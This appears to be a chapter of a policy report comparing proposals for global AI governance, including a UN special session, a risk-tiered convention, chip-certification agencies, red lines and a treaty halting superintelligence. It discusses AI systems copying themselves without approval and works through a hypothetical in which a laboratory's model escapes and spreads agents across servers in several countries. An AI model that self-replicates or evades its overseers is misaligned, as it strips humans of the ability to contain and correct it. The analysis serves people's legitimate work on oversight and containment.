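A citizens' track would add deliberation by citizens to a forum that governments already have. Other reformers want new treaties, new agencies or limits on what anyone may build. Their proposals differ most in how much power states would have to give up, from almost none to control over most of the world's AI chips.

### A special session and a framework convention

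In May 2025 a panel of experts asked the UN General Assembly to hold a special session on artificial general intelligence. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, had convened the panel. According to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel included both Western and Chinese experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lan Xue.

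At the proposed UN General Assembly session, governments would consider an observatory to warn them about progress towards AGI, a certification system, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AI agency. The Assembly can already call such a session, and every UN member could take part. The proposal depends on the assumption that getting every government's attention would lead to further action.

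A year later, Jerome Glenn, who chaired the experts, still listed the session as something for member states to request in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the Council (Glenn, 2026). He also wanted the UN's scientific panel to set up a working group on AGI. He quotes Bengio as saying that the panel had none, and that some members from both industry and universities resisted discussing more hypothetical dangers such as loss of control. The panel did publish its brief on escaped OpenAI agents that September, so the resistance had limits. But a new global forum would draw on much the same governments and experts, and might also prefer to discuss harms that have already happened.

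*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, outlines a possible convention. States would first agree to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make decisions about it legitimately. They would set up a conference of the parties and leave any other bodies to later protocols, so that arguments about new agencies wouldn't delay the first treaty.

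The most urgent protocol would sort AI systems by risk:

- *Negligible risk*: no common rules.
- *Manageable risk*: developers need a licence, which national regulators could issue under shared standards.
- *Tolerable risk*: only a joint international laboratory may develop the system.
- *Unacceptable risk*: nobody may develop it until safety methods improve.

A core group of states could start the protocol, but it would eventually have to cover every country. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want politicians to decide how much risk to accept and scientists to judge how risky each system is. They point to nuclear plants, where the chance of severe core damage typically has to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nuclear engineers can base such estimates on known physics and decades of operation. Nobody can yet say whether a new AI model's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so scientists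 could not reliably sort the most important systems by risk.

### An agency with chips as the reward

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. It would grow out of the network of testing institutes and the AI summits. Testers would compare methods, and summits would turn the best ones into common standards. The agency would begin by checking whether companies had kept their published promises, and would send inspectors into data centres only later.

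A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join, because they could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. Most existing arrangements offer their members no comparable incentive.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that governments do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons. Belfield answers that tests of each new generation of models will supply the missing evidence. Governments now have more such tests, but the summits he expected to turn the results into standards now focus more on development and access.

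The chip agreement would also have the least power over the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because American companies design most advanced chips and China is building its own. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors come mostly from Chinese institutions and companies, argues that export controls make cooperation harder and calls for a system centred on the UN. Belfield's agreement builds on those controls, so China would probably see it as a way to hold back Chinese AI unless China helped decide who got a certificate.

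### Red lines

Some reformers would start with a short list of things that no AI may do. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed several such red lines. For example, an AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not adopted a shared list.

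Any state could accept a red line without joining an organisation. States can also reject a few outcomes even if they disagree about whether AI is good overall. Their ban on blinding lasers shows that they can prohibit a weapon before anyone uses it.

Red lines for AI are difficult to word. If a rule bans systems from copying themselves without approval, a regulator may learn of a breach only after the copies have escaped. A rule could instead ban any system that is able to copy itself, but testers would first have to detect that ability. Someone would also have to decide whether a model counts as able if it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, or only with human help. If each country decided for itself, one might set the threshold for the same red line at a 1% success rate and another at 50%.

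### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until scientists know how to make it safe (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

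The United States and China would form an Executive Council and would each have a veto. The council could later admit others. A technical body under the council would run the system. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train a model, a limit some leading models had already exceeded in 2025. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller projects would need no permission.

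The draft would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. A developer who secretly linked ten such groups could reach that level in about ten weeks, so the draft also prohibits combining small groups of chips.

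These limits would fail if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. The ban starts at 100 times the level where monitoring starts, so after about four years a developer could get the abilities of a banned model from a training run too small to monitor. For this reason the draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike this provision but see no way to make a long halt work without it.

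The proposal accepts that governments do not yet have the will to sign, and suggests starting with measures to build trust and transparency. It assumes that leaders will come to share roughly its view of the danger, and argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 might reasonably worry more about the cures and inventions the world would lose during decades of delay.

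### The case for a new forum

The strongest argument for a new forum is that no existing international body has the authority to stop a dangerous training run. The members of an existing body could grant it that authority, but many joined for other reasons and could block the change. A new forum can start with the states that want it to have that authority.

A new forum can also include companies from the beginning. Employers and workers have voted alongside governments at the International Labour Organization since 1919. AI developers know more about their newest systems than any ministry does, so a forum without them would often be discussing old technology. Letting companies vote on their own limits would invite regulatory capture, but a forum could require evidence from them without giving them a vote.

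Starting early also has value, even if governments disagree about what to do. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI development. People who oppose a halt now might still want governments to be able to order one later. The drafters of the Chernobyl conventions benefited from similar preparation. But a government might resist building an off switch if it feared that a rival would press for its use when doing so suited the rival. Much of the work also remains undone. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions, including what a good emergency plan would look like.

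Finally, some questions concern everyone but fit poorly into existing bodies. Cass-Beggs and colleagues ask how to share AI's benefits, what rights AI systems might have if they gained moral standing, and how to manage the use of outer space if AI makes it much easier to use. There is also no global forum for deciding how fast AI should advance.

Benefit-sharing agreements are easier to reach before the profits arrive. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe it, companies would promise to give away profits above a set level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. If the world economy produced $120 trillion a year, a company that made $1.5 trillion in profit would give away $300 billion. Companies can make this promise now at little expected cost because none expects to reach that level soon, whereas a company already making $1.5 trillion would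 have a strong reason to refuse.

International bodies already deal with some of these questions. A UN committee discusses mining in space, and development banks move money to poorer countries. The moral status of digital minds and the overall pace of AI are better examples of questions that lack a forum, because no international body has clear responsibility for either.

### The long reflection

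A forum could also help people decide what future they want. The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describe a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, then think, perhaps for generations, before making irreversible choices.

They reason that societies have often felt sure about practices, such as slavery, that later generations found appalling. People today probably have moral blind spots too. If they settled other star systems or created billions of digital minds while holding mistaken values, they could spread their mistakes too widely for anyone to correct.

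This kind of deliberation about ends differs from bargaining over risks. Two governments bargaining over an asteroid might each want as much of it as possible and agree to split the mining rights 60 to 40. If they deliberated about ends instead, they would ask whether anyone should own it and what people should use it for, and one might change its mind.

A forum that tried to settle a chip treaty and the status of digital minds in the same meeting might do both badly, because the two tasks have different requirements. Bargaining over a treaty requires the parties that could wreck the deal, and usually some way to detect cheating. Deliberating about ends, such as how to treat digital minds, requires the people who will live with the result, plenty of time, and the freedom to be persuaded without losing a negotiation. Diplomats rarely have that freedom. For instance, a government whose companies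 owned millions of AI workers would have a strong financial reason to deny that those workers had rights.

The economist Robin Hanson objects that postponing irreversible choices for so long would require something like a world government, and that people learn more from trying things than from discussing them. A more modest version would postpone only a few choices. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze existing territorial claims to the continent without deciding who was right, and has lasted more than sixty years. States could freeze claims to other star systems in the same way. But nobody urgently needed Antarctica in 1959, while a state that led in AI might see great value in expanding first. States would find a freeze easier to accept before they knew who would lead, as with other bargains about future power.

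The framework convention includes a possible protocol on "inclusive global reflection" about AGI and sentient AI, which would be a small step in this direction. Such a protocol would not need inspectors or penalties.

### Would it be better to adapt existing bodies?

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argue that two kinds of problem stand in the way of ambitious new institutions. States distrust each other because they see AI as a source of economic and military advantage. International institutions also work badly, because they have more members and harder problems than their founders expected, and their responsibilities overlap. They would rather strengthen existing bodies and coordinate them better, because a new body would leave the distrust in place and add to the overlap.

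They point to the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 members founded in 2020 and which made little progress towards meaningful rules. But they also report that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO to apply it. Both the new body and the old one struggled, so these cases support their diagnosis more than their preference for existing institutions.

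Supporters of new forums can reply that better coordination among existing institutions will not create a power that none of them has. Rivalry between states would make it hard to grant any institution that power, but good design can help. For example, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China inspect each other directly, so neither would have to rely on an international agency's findings. But both countries would keep their vetoes, which makes the treaty easier to accept and harder to enforce against either of them.

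### One centre or many?

Other critics object to putting one body in charge, whether new or existing. The Carnegie Endowment prefers the regime complex described earlier, in which several institutions share the work. Matthijs Maas argues that existing law covers most of the activities AI will change, which also supports a decentralised approach.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, compare good AI governance to the internet, which keeps working when one connection fails. If one forum gets stuck, another can carry on. They think only a network can keep up with AI, and note that governments and companies produced the Hiroshima process, voluntary commitments at the White House and the Bletchley Declaration within about six months in 2023. This is good evidence that a network can produce texts quickly, but because all of those texts were voluntary,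 it is little evidence of whether a network can restrain anyone quickly.

The better arrangement depends on the task. Economists distinguish "best-shot" problems, where one success is enough, from "weakest-link" problems, where one failure defeats the whole effort. Finding a reliable safety test is a best-shot problem. If five independent teams each have a 50% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Containing a dangerous model is a weakest-link problem. If five countries each have a copy and an independent 90% chance of keeping it secure, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

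Having many centres therefore suits research, testing and experiments with different rules, while containment needs common standards and someone who can act when a country fails to meet them. The Carnegie Endowment accepts that some functions may need entirely new institutions. But a central body can also fail. If it wrongly judges a model to be safe and every country relies on that judgement, there will be no independent regulator to challenge it.

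### Forums that cry wolf

More forums could also make things worse. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and one of Roberts's co-authors, compares repeated declarations to printing money, because each new one is worth less if nothing backs it. In his version of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf is real every time, but the villagers stop responding because they have learned that nobody acts on the alarm.

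He thinks this does active harm. Campaigners spend their limited time on drafting principles, and the public assumes that somebody is dealing with the problem. He suggests four signs that a voluntary text may lead to something stronger:

- a date for review or expiry
- a timetable for binding rules
- duties for named actors
- some form of monitoring.

Floridi thinks UNESCO's recommendation and the summit declarations mostly substitute for binding rules. By contrast, Europe's data-protection law grew out of decades of voluntary frameworks.

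Studies of false alarms show that people pay less attention to warnings when nothing follows. But Floridi doesn't measure whether governments now take AI declarations less seriously, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Several companies published safety frameworks as the Seoul deadline approached, and the number of speakers raising AI at the General Assembly has risen sharply. Mentioning AI in a speech takes little effort, so the rise shows that the subject still gets attention but doesn't show that governments take declarations as seriously as before.

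Floridi's argument also leaves room for some new institutions. He wants someone to have clear authority, combine different kinds of expertise and impose credible consequences, and he thinks powerful states and companies exploit decentralised governance. This counts heavily against creating a second annual dialogue with no powers, but in favour of an agency with real powers or a narrow agreement between rivals on catastrophic risks, which he considers more feasible than a comprehensive framework.

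### Could a strong body become dangerous?

An institution that could reliably stop superintelligence would have to know where the world's advanced chips were, approve large training runs and restrict some research. Whoever controlled it could favour their own companies, spy on scientists or keep useful technology from rivals. Under the draft treaty, neither the United States nor China could direct the technical body alone, but together they could make rules for everyone else. Countries that refused to join would lose access to advanced AI chips.

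Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest that narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency could prevent abuse of the treaty.

The reply depends on what would happen without the treaty. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of a harmful and permanent political order in four possible futures. They rated it as middling under a halt or under light regulation like today's, and high in a race led by the US government. They don't expect light regulation to last, so they can still argue that a halt is safer than what would probably come next. But a reader who thinks today's arrangements could continue has less reason to accept the risk of a halt.

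To prevent inspectors from abusing their authority indefinitely, negotiators could make the institution's strongest powers expire unless members renewed them. However, a state that wanted to race ahead in AI development could then wait for those powers to expire.

### A laboratory loses control of a model

To compare the two approaches, suppose Brazil's security services find AI agents running on rented servers in São Paulo. The agents come from an American laboratory that has lost control of a new model, and some copies have already moved to other countries. If the number of copies doubled every day, a week's delay would leave 128 times as many to find.

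**With today's arrangements**, Brazil could order its own server companies to disconnect the agents, perhaps within hours. It could also warn other countries through the contacts that national cybersecurity teams use. But Brazil is not part of the US-China channel or the network of testing institutes, and it has no power over the laboratory, so it would have to ask the US government to act. The UN Security Council could meet quickly, but the United States could veto any decision.

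Under the draft treaty, the laboratory could not legally have trained a model above the limit, which ideally would have prevented the incident. If it trained one anyway, and Brazil and the United States were both members, Brazil would report the training run to the technical body, and the United States would have to halt it if it was still going on. The technical body would tell China and could order a pause on similar training that it was monitoring. Its director-general could also immediately tighten the limits on training and chips for 30 days, after which the new limits would lapse unless the United States and China both approved them.

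The technical body would have a register of large groups of chips, updated at least every 90 days, to help it search for copies. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any listed site from an international airport within 12 hours.

| Question | Today's arrangements | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does Brazil tell? | Washington and whichever partners it chooses | The technical body, which tells the United States and China |
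| Who can stop the laboratory? | The US government, or the company itself | The US government, which has a duty to act |
| Who deals with copies elsewhere? | Each country separately | Each country, with help from a shared register and inspectors |
| How fast? | Hours inside Brazil, with no set time elsewhere | Temporary limits at once, then a joint decision within 30 days |
| What could block action? | American reluctance, or a country that ignores the warning | An American or Chinese veto, or copies on unmonitored chips |

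The treaty would give Brazil a place to report and give somebody authority to act immediately. But either superpower can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could protect its own laboratory. If the laboratory were in a smaller country, Washington and Beijing could act together, and the treaty would be much stronger. The treaty also regulates training more tightly than the use of finished models. Escaped agents that needed only eight H100s could run in an ordinary office outside the monitoring system.

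Governments could achieve much of the improvement without a treaty this ambitious. They could agree to warn any affected country within 24 hours, keep a list of officials who can be reached at night, and decide in advance when server companies must disconnect an escaped model. Brazil would then know whom to call and what to expect, though it would still depend on the US government to stop the laboratory.

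### Which proposals need only a norm?

Those emergency rules are new norms, and existing ministries could carry them out. Other proposals also combine a norm with a body that might not be needed at first.

| Proposal | New norm | New body |
|---|---|---|
| Special session | None by itself | None for the session, though it might lead to one |
| Framework convention | Shared aims, with detailed duties later | A conference of the parties, then others if protocols require them |
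| Agency and chip agreement | Certified regulation as a condition for importing chips | An agency to issue certificates, while national export offices enforce them |
| Red lines | A ban on a few actions or abilities | None to begin with, but shared testing would help |
| Halt on superintelligence | Limits on training, chips and research | A council and a technical body |

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious and irreversible danger. If they are right, governments that do nothing are already breaking the law, and states might not need a new legal rule to begin regulating.

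Lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. The principle also gives little guidance on how strict the rules should be, because delaying AI could itself lead to deaths if it postponed new medicines. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, as it did on climate change. The court's answer would not be binding, but it could give citizens and national courts a stronger basis for demanding action.

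A norm can work without a new body when states want to follow it and can see when others break it. A duty to warn neighbours about an escaped model nearly meets both conditions, because the neighbours may find the model running on their own servers. A secret training run leaves no such trace abroad, so a state that agreed to halt training would want inspectors before it trusted its rivals to comply.
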